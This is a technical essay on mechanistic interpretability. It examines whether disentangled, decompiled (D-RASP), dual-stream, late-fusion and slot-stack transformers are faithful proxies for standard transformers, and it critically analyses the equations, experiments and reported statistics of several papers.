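Each head appends a block as wide as the vector it read. A layer with $m_\ell$ heads therefore adds $m_\ell\, d_{\ell-1}$ coordinates to the $d_{\ell-1}$ already there:

$$d_\ell = (1 + m_\ell)\, d_{\ell-1}, \qquad d_0 = S + T.$$

The toy vector grows from 7 coordinates to 14 after one layer with one head. A second such layer would bring it to 28 and a third to 56.

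Without its feed-forward layers, GPT-2 small in disentangled form would start with 51,281 dimensions at each position, from its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its 1,024 positions. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and would multiply the width by 13. The final width would be $51{,}281 \times 13^{12}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$, dimensions, compared with 768 in the standard stream. At two bytes per number, the vector for a single token would take up 2.4 million terabytes.

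The factor of $13^{12}$ counts the routes information can take through the model. In each layer, information either stays where it is or moves through one of 12 heads, and the disentangled vector reserves a block for each combination. Most of this vector is redundant, since $Z_L$ compresses all of it into 768 numbers without changing the output. But the exact rewriting of even a small language model is too large to build, let alone read, so experiments with the disentangled form use tiny models. In a typical case, Nichani and colleagues used 10 tokens, 20 positions and two layers with one head each, which gives widths of 30, 60 and 120.

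### Rewriting a trained model as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) apply much the same idea to trained GPT-2-style models, including their feed-forward layers, and then cut the result down to a readable size. They translate each model into D-RASP, a version of the small programming language RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

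A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which are one-hot vectors for the token and its position. The `select` operation computes attention scores from two variables, and `aggregate` takes a weighted average of a variable, using the softmax of those scores as weights. An element-wise operation represents a feed-forward layer, and `project` turns variables into logits.

In the first layer, each head's score multiplies out into four terms. Write $t$ and $p$ for the one-hot token and position vectors and $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$. Then the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

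$$t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_j.$$

These are the token and position products from the standard model's score, but each has its own `select` line and its own table of weights with labelled rows and columns. A reader can use the fourth table, which has one row and one column per position, to check whether a head attends to the previous word because of its position, and the first table to check whether it does so because of which words they are. The head's output becomes two new variables, an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors, much like the appended block in a disentangled transformer.

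A feed-forward layer becomes a single operation that combines all earlier variables as the original model would, then applies the original function to the result. The translation is exact, but its output is a vector of the model's width whose coordinates have no labels, so the program includes the layer without explaining what it computes.

To make layer normalisation linear, Huang and colleagues also assume that a constant can replace its division by the standard deviation with negligible effect on the model's behaviour. They cite Baroni's GPT-2 models as a reason to expect this, and they test it for each model by training the constants and checking whether the predictions stay the same. If the replacement is exact, their theorem guarantees a D-RASP program with the same input-output map as the transformer. The program can be computed from the transformer's weights, and the residual stream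 at each layer is a linear function of the program's variables.

The program has one variable for each route through the heads, and each head needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the program's length grows exponentially with the model's depth. A model with one layer of four heads takes 56 lines, and one with four such layers takes 16,201,616. GPT-2 small would take more than $10^{26}$ lines by the same counting rule.

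### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues prune the transformer before expanding it, so they never write out the full program. They first look for connections to cut between whole components (heads, feed-forward layers, embeddings). For each connection, they train a mask that determines whether to keep it and a constant vector to replace it if it is cut. The training objective penalises the number of connections and the change in the model's output probabilities. They then expand the surviving connections into separate routes and prune again, splitting feed-forward layers into pieces with one input each where they can. In the last round, they prune individual query-key products. They also try to replace the remaining tables with ready-made ones, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query".

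They judge the result by *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. They call a decompilation successful if at least one program reaches 90 per cent, and they keep the shortest program that does.

The theorem guarantees an exact match before pruning, but people read the short program produced by pruning. This program is a derived proxy. The 90 per cent figure measures the fidelity of its outputs on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, so up to one input in ten may give a different output. The evidence about mechanism is better than this figure alone suggests, because most of the program's parts come from the target's own weights, but pruning and refitting can introduce errors.

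### Which models became short programs

The target models were small, with 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads per layer, and a stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained each model on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested whether it *length-generalised*, meaning it still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tasks comprised 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and adding, and 17 formal languages, in which the model must list every symbol that could legally come next. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best, along with some others for comparison.

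Some of the programs are very short. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to three lines, which average the token vectors to get a histogram and use it as the logits. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the program from a two-layer model contains the two steps of an induction head. In a one-layer model that sorts integers, the head gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the feed-forward layer selects the strongest candidate.

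On eight of the algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to longer inputs, and the researchers could decompile it. On parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats, no model generalised, and decompilation failed. Among the formal languages, 14 had a model that generalised, and the researchers recovered programs from 9 of those models. They recovered none for the three languages where no model generalised.

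Layer normalisation was the obstacle in all five failures among generalising models. One of the five was a model for brackets nested up to three deep. The method turned the models for depths of 2, 4 and 12 into programs that compare counts of opening and closing brackets. Depth 3 alone seems unlikely to need a different kind of algorithm, and the model was right on every test input, so this failure may be due more to the method than to the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program that exists.

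They interpret the failures on non-generalising models differently, as a sign that these models rely on tangled heuristics and contain no short program to find. But the failures could also arise because such models behave erratically on long inputs, and a program would have to reproduce that behaviour too. To test this, they took six models that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on training lengths but poor on long inputs, and required a program to match the model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the models could then be decompiled. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still left match accuracy near zero, although the original models solved their tasks almost perfectly at that length.

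The link between generalising and decompiling is looser when only the random seed varies. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task with the same architecture and settings:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
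| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Two models trained on the interleaved task became programs although they did not generalise, and three trained on the last task generalised but did not become programs. The final column matters more for the use of proxies, because it shows how many different programs the seeds produced. Every seed produced the same program for the simplest tasks, but for most of the copying tasks different seeds produced several programs, even with the same architecture and the same kind of training data.

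Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to language models. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They think such a model may contain short programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as the best evidence so far.

### The disentangled form in theory papers

Theorists mostly start by building or training a small disentangled model, prove something about it, and cite the equivalence theorem to connect it to standard transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) is unusually explicit about this. It calls the disentangled form "a reasonable proxy for its standard counterpart", citing the equivalence theorem and the fact that earlier theorists chose the same form because it preserves the computations of interest. It then uses the form to explain why models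 fail to generalise, but the theorem doesn't support claims about why training goes wrong, because it only covers what the architecture can compute.

Some of the papers rely only on the equivalence that the theorem proves. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) sets by hand all the weights of a two-layer model that predicts the next token from the last $k$. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the tokens at distances 1 to $k$ into separate blocks. A head in the second layer compares those blocks with the ones at earlier positions and averages the tokens that followed the matches. Separate blocks make this construction easy to write down, and the theorem implies that a wide enough standard transformer can do the same computation. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), which studies how transformers choose between causal structures in context, cites the equivalence in the same way.

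Claims about training need further support. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which each token depends on one earlier token, its "parent". The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent to child change from sequence to sequence. In a disentangled model trained on this task, nearly all weights stayed small except in three blocks. The position-position block of the first attention matrix came to encode each position's parent. A block of the second attention matrix compares the current token with the parents that the first head retrieved, and a block of the output matrix turns the result into the model's output. When every token's parent is the token just before it, this circuit is an induction head.

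They then proved that gradient descent finds this solution, but for an even simpler model, in which they fixed everything outside the important blocks at its final pattern and trained the two attention blocks one after the other. The equivalence theorem covers the step from the standard to the disentangled form, but neither of these later simplifications.

To check the result, they also trained a standard transformer with two attention layers, a feed-forward layer between them and a summed stream of 30 dimensions, a setup the theorem doesn't cover. They compared the first head's attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, with the map of parents by eye, and the two roughly matched. In a randomly generated graph, though, the standard model's positions without a parent attended to the first token, whereas in the disentangled solution they spread their attention evenly. The paper's numerical result,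 an average weight of 0.837 on the correct parent over 20 random graphs, comes from the disentangled models.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, made a fuller comparison. In their task, each token depends on one of the last few tokens, and the model has to infer from the sequence how often each distance applies. They constructed a three-layer disentangled transformer for it by hand:

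1. The first layer's attention weights estimate which distance produced each token, and the head stores the estimates in one slot per distance.
2. The second layer averages the estimates over the sequence.
3. The third layer attends to recent tokens in line with those averages, so that the output can combine their predictions.

This amounts to one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion then trained a disentangled and a standard three-layer transformer from scratch. Across a range of sequence lengths, both came about as close to the true probabilities as the construction did. On sequences of 64 tokens, the attention maps of the construction and both trained models had high and low entries in the same places. D'Angelo and Flammarion did not intervene on either trained model to test whether the standard one uses the stored estimates in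 the same way.

In a related result, a five-layer disentangled model performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. The paper presents this as a comparison of performance and does not conclude that the model carries out two steps. With longer sequences, the model's accuracy varied between seeds and sometimes differed noticeably from that of the two-step method.

Other papers change the architecture further to make the mathematics tractable. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), which studies points where training nearly stalls, makes the first layer attend by position alone. In the second layer, it holds the value matrix fixed and removes the residual connection. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses merged query-key matrices and no value matrices. It compares the disentangled vector to a very wide ordinary residual stream in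 which all activations are nearly orthogonal.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal assumption in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They keep the summed stream but require each head to write into its own subspace, orthogonal to everything already there. They call this the main simplification of their analysis. It can hold only loosely in models of real size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that each write into up to 64 dimensions, or 9,216 in total, but its stream has room for only 768 orthogonal directions.

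### What the equivalence leaves open

Two models that can compute the same functions can still learn differently, and the merged matrix $A$ is one reason this happens here. Consider an attention weight that is a single parameter $a$ in one model and a product $qk$ in the other, where the loss has slope $g$ with respect to that weight. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by $-\eta g$. In the other model, it changes $q$ by $-\eta g k$ and $k$ by $-\eta g q$, so the product changes by about $-\eta g (q^2 + k^2)$. If $q$ and $k$ are both 0.1, the product moves fifty times more slowly than $a$. If both are zero, it never moves. Nichani and colleagues start the attention matrices of their main experiments at zero, which works for the merged form, but a standard transformer whose query and key matrices all started at zero would attend evenly to all earlier positions throughout training.

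Standard models start from small random weights, so they do learn, but they can form the parts of a circuit in a different order than the disentangled model does. A proof that the disentangled model learns its first layer before its second is therefore only weak evidence about the order in a standard model.

Equivalence also doesn't determine which of several solutions training will find. Musat and colleagues show that this can be sensitive to the starting weights even within one architecture. In a model with three layers and one head in each, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. Some of the boundaries between outcomes were sharp, and whether a circuit formed could depend on the starting strength of a connection it does not use. For instance, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed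 to need a strong initial connection between layers 2 and 3, perhaps because that connection suppressed the third circuit. If such small differences can change which of several circuits with the same function forms, the change from summed to separate streams could too. The exact rewriting avoids this problem because it is applied to a standard model that has already been trained.

Feed-forward layers are the largest gap. The equivalence theorem excludes them, and although the induction-like tasks in the theory papers hardly need them, they hold most of a language model's parameters. D-RASP includes them exactly, but as functions that still need interpreting. After pruning, 88 per cent of the feed-forward operations in Huang and colleagues' final programs had only one input, which makes them easier to interpret, but the researchers could replace only 19 per cent with a ready-made operation.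 For the rest, someone has to work out what the function does from its inputs and outputs. That is feasible when a model has learned one task with a small alphabet. In a language model, the same feed-forward layer processes every kind of text, and neither theorem provides a way to break it into readable parts.

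## Language models trained with separate streams

The exact rewritings keep each feed-forward layer as a block that someone still has to interpret. The Dual-Stream Transformer also keeps these layers whole, but stores their outputs separately from those of the attention heads. It is a language model trained from scratch, so no theorem relates it to any particular standard transformer. Its design still determines which kinds of information can move between positions, and one can work this out from the equations without training a model.

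### Two streams, and mixing between heads

At each position $i$ the model keeps a token stream $t_i$, which starts as the token's embedding, and a context stream $c_i$, which starts at zero. Attention writes to the first and the feed-forward layers write to the second. Without normalisation, one layer computes

$$t_i' = t_i + \sum_r O_r V_r \sum_{j\le i} A^{(r)}_{ij}\, t_j, \qquad c_i' = c_i + F(t_i' + c_i),$$

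where $A^{(r)}$ is the attention pattern of head $r$, $V_r$ and $O_r$ are its value and output matrices, and $F$ is the feed-forward layer. The queries and keys behind $A^{(r)}$ come from the sum $t + c$. The output layer reads the sum as well. Only the values come from a single stream.

The design also restricts how heads exchange information. The base model has 512 dimensions and 8 heads, and each head has its own slice of 64 dimensions. With *dense mixing*, as in a standard transformer, any coordinate can influence any other, and each value or output matrix has 262,144 parameters. With *independent mixing*, each slice has its own small matrix and no information passes between slices, which takes 32,768 parameters in total. *Kronecker mixing* needs only 64 parameters, one for each ordered pair of heads, and adds scaled copies of whole slices to one another. For example, if one slice holds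 (1, 2) and another holds (3, 4), adding the second to the first with weight 0.5 gives (2.5, 4).

A researcher can print those 64 numbers for each layer and see which heads feed which. In a trained model, the numbers stayed near 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the deepest ones, and one head acted as a hub. The numbers give only the strength of each connection, so the researcher still has to find out what the slices contain.

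In the stricter variant with a frozen token stream, $t_i$ keeps its starting value through all layers, and both attention and the feed-forward layers write to the context stream.

### Where the published descriptions disagree

*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) builds on this variant. Its Late Fusion Architecture has a frozen token stream, independent mixing in the attention layers, and ordinary dense feed-forward layers.

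In the paper's main text, attention adds its output to the context stream. One part of the appendix, under a heading that names the late-fusion model, says attention adds to the token stream instead, and a later part returns to the context stream. Only the context-stream version fits a frozen token stream, because a stream that attention updates isn't frozen. The later part also sets the value and output matrices to the identity for all the frozen-stream models, which would leave dense or independent mixing nothing to act on in those matrices. This last question doesn't affect which routes information can take through the model.

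How position enters the model is less clear. The equations start the token stream from token embeddings alone and have no position term, but a table of design features places position in the frozen token stream. If that stream includes position vectors, heads can move them as content. If the model rotates queries and keys instead, position affects only where a head reads. With neither, heads could still get some information about order because each position can attend only to earlier ones. What a "position head" does in this model depends on which of these applies.

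Every layer computes its queries, keys and feed-forward output from the sum of the two streams, so the streams stay separate only in storage and in the value path. The name "late fusion" can therefore mislead, because it refers to the streams joining only at the output.

### Which routes are closed

The toy model that read "the cat sat" can show what the value path leaves out. Count its position vectors as part of the token stream. At "cat" the stream starts at (1, 2), the head adds (0, 1) and the neuron adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 5). Now add a second layer whose head, at "sat", attends only to "cat" and takes the second coordinate as its value:

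- In a standard transformer, the head retrieves 5.
- With a separate token stream that attention updates, it retrieves 3, because the neuron's 2 is in the context stream.
- With a frozen token stream, it retrieves 2, which is all that the embedding of "cat" contributed.

The general case follows from the first equation. Each head delivers to position $i$ a weighted sum of the vectors $t_j$, which never include feed-forward results, so no head can carry a feed-forward result from one position to another. If the token stream is also frozen, $t_j$ contains no attention output either, so a later head can't pass on an earlier head's output. With the attention patterns held fixed, replacing the context stream at every other position with random numbers would not change the output at position $i$.

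When the attention patterns can vary, those results still matter because they enter the keys. They can change how much attention position $j$ receives, but each head can transmit this only through a single weight per position. A frozen-stream model still allows query and key composition, but not value composition.

| Design | Values come from | Can a later head move an earlier head's output? | Can it move a feed-forward result? |
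|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | the single stream | yes | yes |
| Two streams, attention updates the token stream | token stream | yes | no |
| Frozen token stream, as in late fusion | token stream | no | no |
| Frozen token stream, values from the sum | both streams | yes | yes |

A model with a frozen token stream can still form an induction head. The earlier head's output reaches the induction head through the keys, and the induction head copies only the source token's own embedding, which the token stream keeps intact. The model cannot chain two previous-token heads, so it would have to attend two places back directly.

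The table's last row describes a model from Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*. Its token stream is frozen, but its values come from the sum $x = t + c$. Since every component reads $x$, and everything is added to $c$, one layer computes

$$x' = t + \big(c + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + F(x)\big) = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + F(x),$$

with $F$ reading the stream after attention, as usual. This is the standard update. Kerce presents the freezing as a way to stop the network from hiding redundant computation in the token stream, but on these equations it is bookkeeping. The model computes exactly what a single-stream transformer with the same weights computes. (It also has a learned gate on each head, which many standard designs could adopt unchanged.) As a proxy for that single-stream model it would be perfect, and it would be no easier to read.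 Two models can both have a "frozen token stream" and differ this much, so the first thing to check is where the values come from.

### Factual recall as a test case

Factual recall in a standard transformer uses one of the closed routes. An example is completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), early layers first add attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, mostly through their feed-forward sublayers. Attention at the end of the prompt then extracts the attribute that completes it.

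In that work, when an attention layer's output ranked the right attribute first, the same attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention layer picks it out from among many others. When the researchers replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, before the enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Attention therefore moves something that the layers before it computed at the subject. About half of the extractions survived even in the worst case, so other routes may also contribute.

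A late-fusion model can't do this. The output of its feed-forward layers at "Tower" stays at that position, and a head at the end of the prompt receives only the embedding of "Tower" from it. The model could still answer by gathering "Eiffel" and "Tower" separately at the last position, where a feed-forward layer could look up "Paris". A two-stream model with an updating token stream could first move "Eiffel" to the "Tower" position and then move both together to the last position, but it would also have to look up "Paris" there.

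A study of recall in a late-fusion model might correctly find that the model looks up facts where it makes the prediction, but it would be a mistake to assume that a standard transformer does the same. Even a very accurate attention pattern wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both models would attend from "of" to "Tower". Failing to find any attribute being moved in a late-fusion model is also no evidence about whether standard transformers move attributes, because the late-fusion architecture rules that mechanism out.

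This prediction follows from the equations but still needs to be tested by experiment. Kerce and Fox tested pronoun resolution in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that would teach a model few facts. One useful experiment, which needs only a standard model, would be to remove the feed-forward contributions from its values, leave them in its queries and keys, and see which behaviours survive. A separated model might use the same mechanism for those behaviours.

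### What separation costs

Kerce and Fox compared a standard transformer with three frozen-stream models. All had six layers of six heads, and their sizes ranged from 13 to 22 million parameters. The late-fusion model sits between a model with dense mixing throughout and one that restricts mixing in the feed-forward layers as well:

| Model | Validation loss | Increase over standard | Position-dependent heads | Highest position score in last layer | Effect of suppressing those heads |
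|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8114 | – | 3 | 0.058 | −0.298 |
| Frozen stream, dense mixing | 1.8399 | 1.6% | – | – | – |
| Late fusion | 1.9063 | 5.2% | 7 | 0.276 | −0.158 |
| Fully restricted mixing | 2.1019 | 16.0% | 5 | 0.032 | −0.672 |

Freezing the token stream raised the loss very little. On children's stories, at least, a small model performs almost as well without moving feed-forward results between positions. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that their two-layer model hardly used value composition. We can't infer much from either result about large models that have to recall facts. Most of the increase in loss came from restricting the mixing, and expressing it as a percentage of loss makes it look smaller than it is. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 10 per cent higher for late fusion than for the standard model, and 34 per cent higher for the fully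 restricted model.

The corresponding figures for the Dual-Stream Transformer use a different baseline, a model with dense mixing and a frozen token stream. On grade-school teaching material, loss rose from 2.42 for this baseline to 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in the attention layers, 2.50 with independent mixing there, and 2.62 with independent mixing everywhere. The designers summarise the last result as an 8 per cent increase in loss for maximum interpretability. That figure excludes any increase caused by freezing the token stream.

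They also sharpened the attention of trained models by multiplying the scores by up to 16 before the softmax, which pushes each head toward reading from a single position. Loss rose by 20 per cent with dense mixing (from 1.80 to 2.16), by 16 per cent with Kronecker mixing and by 27 per cent with independent mixing. The designers take the lack of a collapse as a sign that the models learn discrete algorithms and need little of the softer averaging. A rise from 1.87 to 2.38, the independent case, multiplies perplexity by about 1.7, though, so the softer weights were doing something. The models with the least mixing between heads, which ought to be the most readable, also coped worst. And since every model in the test had a frozen token stream, it can't show that separation made the difference. (Whether a sharp attention pattern explains a model's behaviour is a separate question again.)

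### Heads for pronouns and heads for position

Kerce and Fox tested how often each head attended most strongly to the right antecedent for 29 pronouns and similar references. The late-fusion model's best head, the fourth in the fifth layer, did so 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for the standard model's best head. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is less than the 3.4 points that a single case is worth, which suggests that the two heads were not scored on quite the same cases.

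The stronger evidence for specialisation is that twelve heads in the late-fusion model were right more than 30 per cent of the time, against seven in the standard model. This could equally count as less concentration, since the task is spread over more heads. An account of the Dual-Stream Transformer gives the same 48.3 per cent for a head in the same position, but compares it with 25 to 30 per cent across the heads of a dense model. That makes the specialisation look much greater than comparing the best heads of each model does.

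Kerce and Fox also scored how much each head's attention depends on the target's position. They used pairs of prompts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." and the same text with "a box and a key" instead. A head that follows meaning should attend to the key in both prompts, while a head that follows position will switch to the box. They report a highest score of 0.276 for late fusion and 0.058 for the standard model, and conclude that position information dissolves by the middle layers of a standard transformer.

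The figure of 0.058 is the standard model's highest score in its last layer only. The paper's map of all 36 heads shows one in the standard model's second layer at 0.19 and one in its fifth at 0.12, both well above the 0.075 threshold the paper uses to call a head position-dependent. Across all layers, the late-fusion model's highest score is about 1.5 times the standard model's, while the quoted figures suggest nearly 5 times. The position-dependent heads are still distributed differently, with five of the late-fusion model's seven in the last two layers, compared with one of the standard model's three.

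Another measure is the share of heads that keep the same target when the nouns swap places. Averaged over three pairs of nouns, this share was 42 per cent for late fusion, 19 for the standard model and 11 for the fully restricted one. The order was different for one pair, on which the fully restricted model reached 33 per cent, late fusion 27 and the standard model 20.

### Suppressing the position heads

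If position and meaning run through different heads, removing the position heads should not affect how the model handles meaning. Kerce and Fox disabled every head above the threshold and measured how strongly the model still favored the sensible noun, the key in the example, over the distractor. The change, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference in means divided by the spread of the scores), was −0.158 for late fusion. Their abstract reports −0.672 for the baselines, which it describes as "catastrophic entanglement."

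That second figure belongs to the fully restricted model, which also has separate streams and keeps its token stream frozen. The standard transformer scored −0.298. The smallest and largest effects therefore both came from models with separate streams, with the standard model in between, so the amount of mixing seems to matter more than the separation of streams.

The late-fusion result is weaker than it looks for another reason, which is that the model had only a tiny preference for the sensible noun before suppression. Suppression cut that preference from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86 per cent. The fully restricted model's preference fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66 per cent, but was still stronger than late fusion's had been at the start. Late fusion has the smaller *d* because its initial preference was smaller relative to the spread of its scores.

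The choice of heads also undermines the idea that different heads have separate functions. In the map of all heads, the late-fusion model's best head for pronouns has a position score of 0.23, the second highest in the model. The researchers therefore silenced it as one of the seven "position" heads, though elsewhere they describe it as a semantic head. When they suppressed only the most position-dependent head, the preference for the sensible noun rose slightly in the late-fusion model and fell in the standard one. This gentler test is better evidence for separate functions, but it covers only one head in each model.

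### Training changes the layout too

Kerce asked whether a different training objective would stop language models from compensating for a removed head. In *per-layer supervision*, the model must predict the next token from the stream at every layer, with a small penalty for errors in the earlier layers. Kerce trained two six-layer models that differed only in whether they used per-layer supervision, and removed the same pairs of heads from both.

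On eight prompts that test capitalisation, removing two heads in the last layer lowered the probability of the right answer by 11.4 per cent in the supervised model and 2.1 per cent in the control. On 16 prompts about gendered pronouns, removing another pair of heads lowered the probability by 2.0 and 0.3 per cent respectively. The largest ratio between the two models' effects, 23 to 1, comes from 50 harder pronoun puzzles, where removal *raised* the probability by an average of 1.15 per cent in the supervised model and 0.05 per cent in the control. The confidence intervals for both averages include zero, so the ratio means very little. The standard deviation across puzzles is more informative, at 6.32 per cent in the supervised model and 0.63 per cent in the control.

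A simpler explanation for some of these gaps is that heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so heads with the same number in two separately trained models need not do the same job. Kerce's chart of all the combinations suggests that they did different jobs in these two models. Removing the pair that mattered for capitalisation in the supervised model reduced the control's performance on gendered pronouns by 3.3 per cent, a larger drop than removing either pair caused in the supervised model on that task. The control may handle gender with different heads. (The chart also gives smaller effects on capitalisation than the ones above, 2.7 and 0.7 per cent.) Researchers need a way to match heads between two models before comparing the effects of ablation.

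The change in training objective also shifted computation between layers. In the supervised model, 26 per cent of predictions had settled by the second layer, compared with 5 per cent in the control. Both models had the same architecture, which by its equations was a standard transformer with gates. So a model trained with per-layer supervision to make it more readable may no longer match an ordinary one layer by layer, even if its separate streams don't block any path for information.

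### A larger model with a slot for every layer

*Delta Slot-Stack 236M* is about ten times the size of these models. A hobbyist designed it, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code and the model card. The model has ten layers with ten attention heads each and was trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each attention layer writes its output to its own slot, which later layers don't change, and an extra slot holds the token embedding.

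That makes 11 slots of 1,280 dimensions, or 14,080 in total. Each layer adds one slot of fixed width, so the total width grows in proportion to depth, more slowly than in the disentangled transformer. However, each slot can hold a blend of information from earlier slots.

The feed-forward layers do the reading. In layer $k$, with $s_j$ for the content of slot $j$, the feed-forward layer computes

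$$W\Big[\Big(\sum_{j<k} G_j s_j\Big)\odot U s_k\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The result feeds the next attention layer, so feed-forward results can travel between positions here. Each earlier slot has its own matrix $G_j$. To find out whether layer 7 uses what layer 3 wrote, a researcher can set one matrix to zero and measure the loss.

The test showed that separate storage does not prevent redundancy. In the eighth layer, zeroing any one of these matrices raised the loss by at most 0.016, but zeroing all of them raised it by 0.571. A researcher who tested the matrices only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

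A patching experiment gave cleaner results. The designer ran the model on pairs of sequences that differed in one token, so that the right answer was "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. Copying the outputs of three heads from the "cat" run into the "dog" run changed the answer to "cat" every time. About 90 of the 100 heads had no measurable effect. The task relied on special tokens that the designer had inserted throughout training to train retrieval, so it may be much more regular than ordinary language.

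The model card is a reasonably reliable description. Its parameter counts add up, and it lists failed hypotheses and withdrawn claims. Its largest gap is the lack of a standard transformer of the same size, which might have produced an equally clean patching result. The designer did train both versions at 48 million parameters, and the slot version's loss was 0.07 higher. The design also scales badly with depth. Every layer needs a matrix for each slot before it, and a 24-layer version trained unstably.

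One experiment on the card is evidence against using the model as a proxy. A standard feed-forward layer applies one matrix to the sum of all earlier outputs, so it treats every source alike: $G(s_0 + s_1 + \dots) = Gs_0 + Gs_1 + \dots$. When the designer forced the trained model's matrices into this shared form, up to a scaling factor for each slot, the loss rose by 14.18, from 3.16 to 17.34. Removing a random part of the same size from the matrices raised it by only 3.41. A loss of 17.34 is much worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing evenly among the model's 50,000 or so tokens.

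The trained slot-stack model depends heavily on treating its sources differently. A standard transformer can do this too, but only by using output matrices, which the slot-stack model lacks, to make each layer write in different directions of the shared stream. A stream of 14,080 dimensions would have room for every slot, but nobody has shown that a standard model of ordinary width would learn the same circuits.

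### Readable replacements

Kerce and Fox want a model whose workings people can inspect and adjust, to use in place of a standard transformer in fields such as medicine and law. For that purpose, a 5 per cent higher loss may be acceptable, and it doesn't matter whether GPT-2 has the same heads. Every difference they report from the standard model counts as a success for the replacement, but it also makes their model weaker evidence about standard transformers. If their layer-by-layer results are right, a researcher who found position heads in the last layers of a late-fusion model would be wrong to look for them at the same depth in a standard one.

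Separating streams does not always reduce performance. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) use one stream to predict the next token and another to store what later predictions will need. At 1.6 billion parameters, their model matched the loss of a standard transformer trained on 47 billion tokens while using 2.6 times fewer tokens. Across their experiments, the design scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on downstream tasks. They attribute these gains to the separation of the two roles and show that the gradients during training differ fundamentally from those of a standard transformer. The results make the design a strong candidate to replace the standard transformer, but because it learns from different gradients, it is a poor guide to what a standard transformer learns.

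Separating the streams also changes the geometry of the intermediate layers. In *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, Kerce (2026) trained models with and without separate streams, and with and without per-layer supervision, at matched size and vocabulary. He decoded each intermediate vector into token probabilities and measured how many directions the output vectors of the likely tokens varied in. This *effective rank* was about 8 out of 516 dimensions in standard models. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without per-layer supervision, which had a smaller effect. When the effective rank is low, steering a model by adding a vector to its stream tends to affect unintended tokens. A vector that steers a separated model with few side effects may therefore have more of them in a standard model, even if both models represent the concept.

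## What matching attention patterns would and would not show

Attention patterns are the easiest internals to compare between a separated model and a standard one. The two models' hidden vectors may differ in width and share no coordinates, but on a ten-token sentence every head in either model has a ten-by-ten table of attention weights. Nichani and colleagues, and D'Angelo and Flammarion, put these tables side by side to compare disentangled and standard transformers. Agreement between the tables does not by itself show that information flows through both models in the same way.

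For one pair of heads, that conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. On the inputs tested, a head in the proxy and a head in the target have the same attention pattern.
2. The vectors that the two heads read from hold the same information.
3. The two heads move the same part of that information, in the same amount.
4. Later layers do the same thing with what arrives.
5. So information flows the same way in both models.

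A comparison of patterns can establish the first claim and none of the others. Leaving out bias terms, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O W_V\, x.$$

An attention pattern gives only the weights $A_{ij}$. Two models with identical attention patterns can still differ in the source vectors $x_j$, the transformation $f$, and how later layers use $o_i$.

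### Equal weights on different content

Two heads with the same attention pattern can have opposite effects, one promoting repetition and the other suppressing it. Suppose a head in each of two models puts a weight of 0.9 on "cat" and the remaining 0.1 on a token whose transformed vector is zero. In the first model, $f$ turns the vector at "cat" into one that adds 5 to the logit of "cat", so the head raises that logit by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and multiplies the odds that "cat" comes next by about 90. In the second model, $f$ produces the opposite vector, so the head lowers the logit by 4.5 and divides the odds by about 90.

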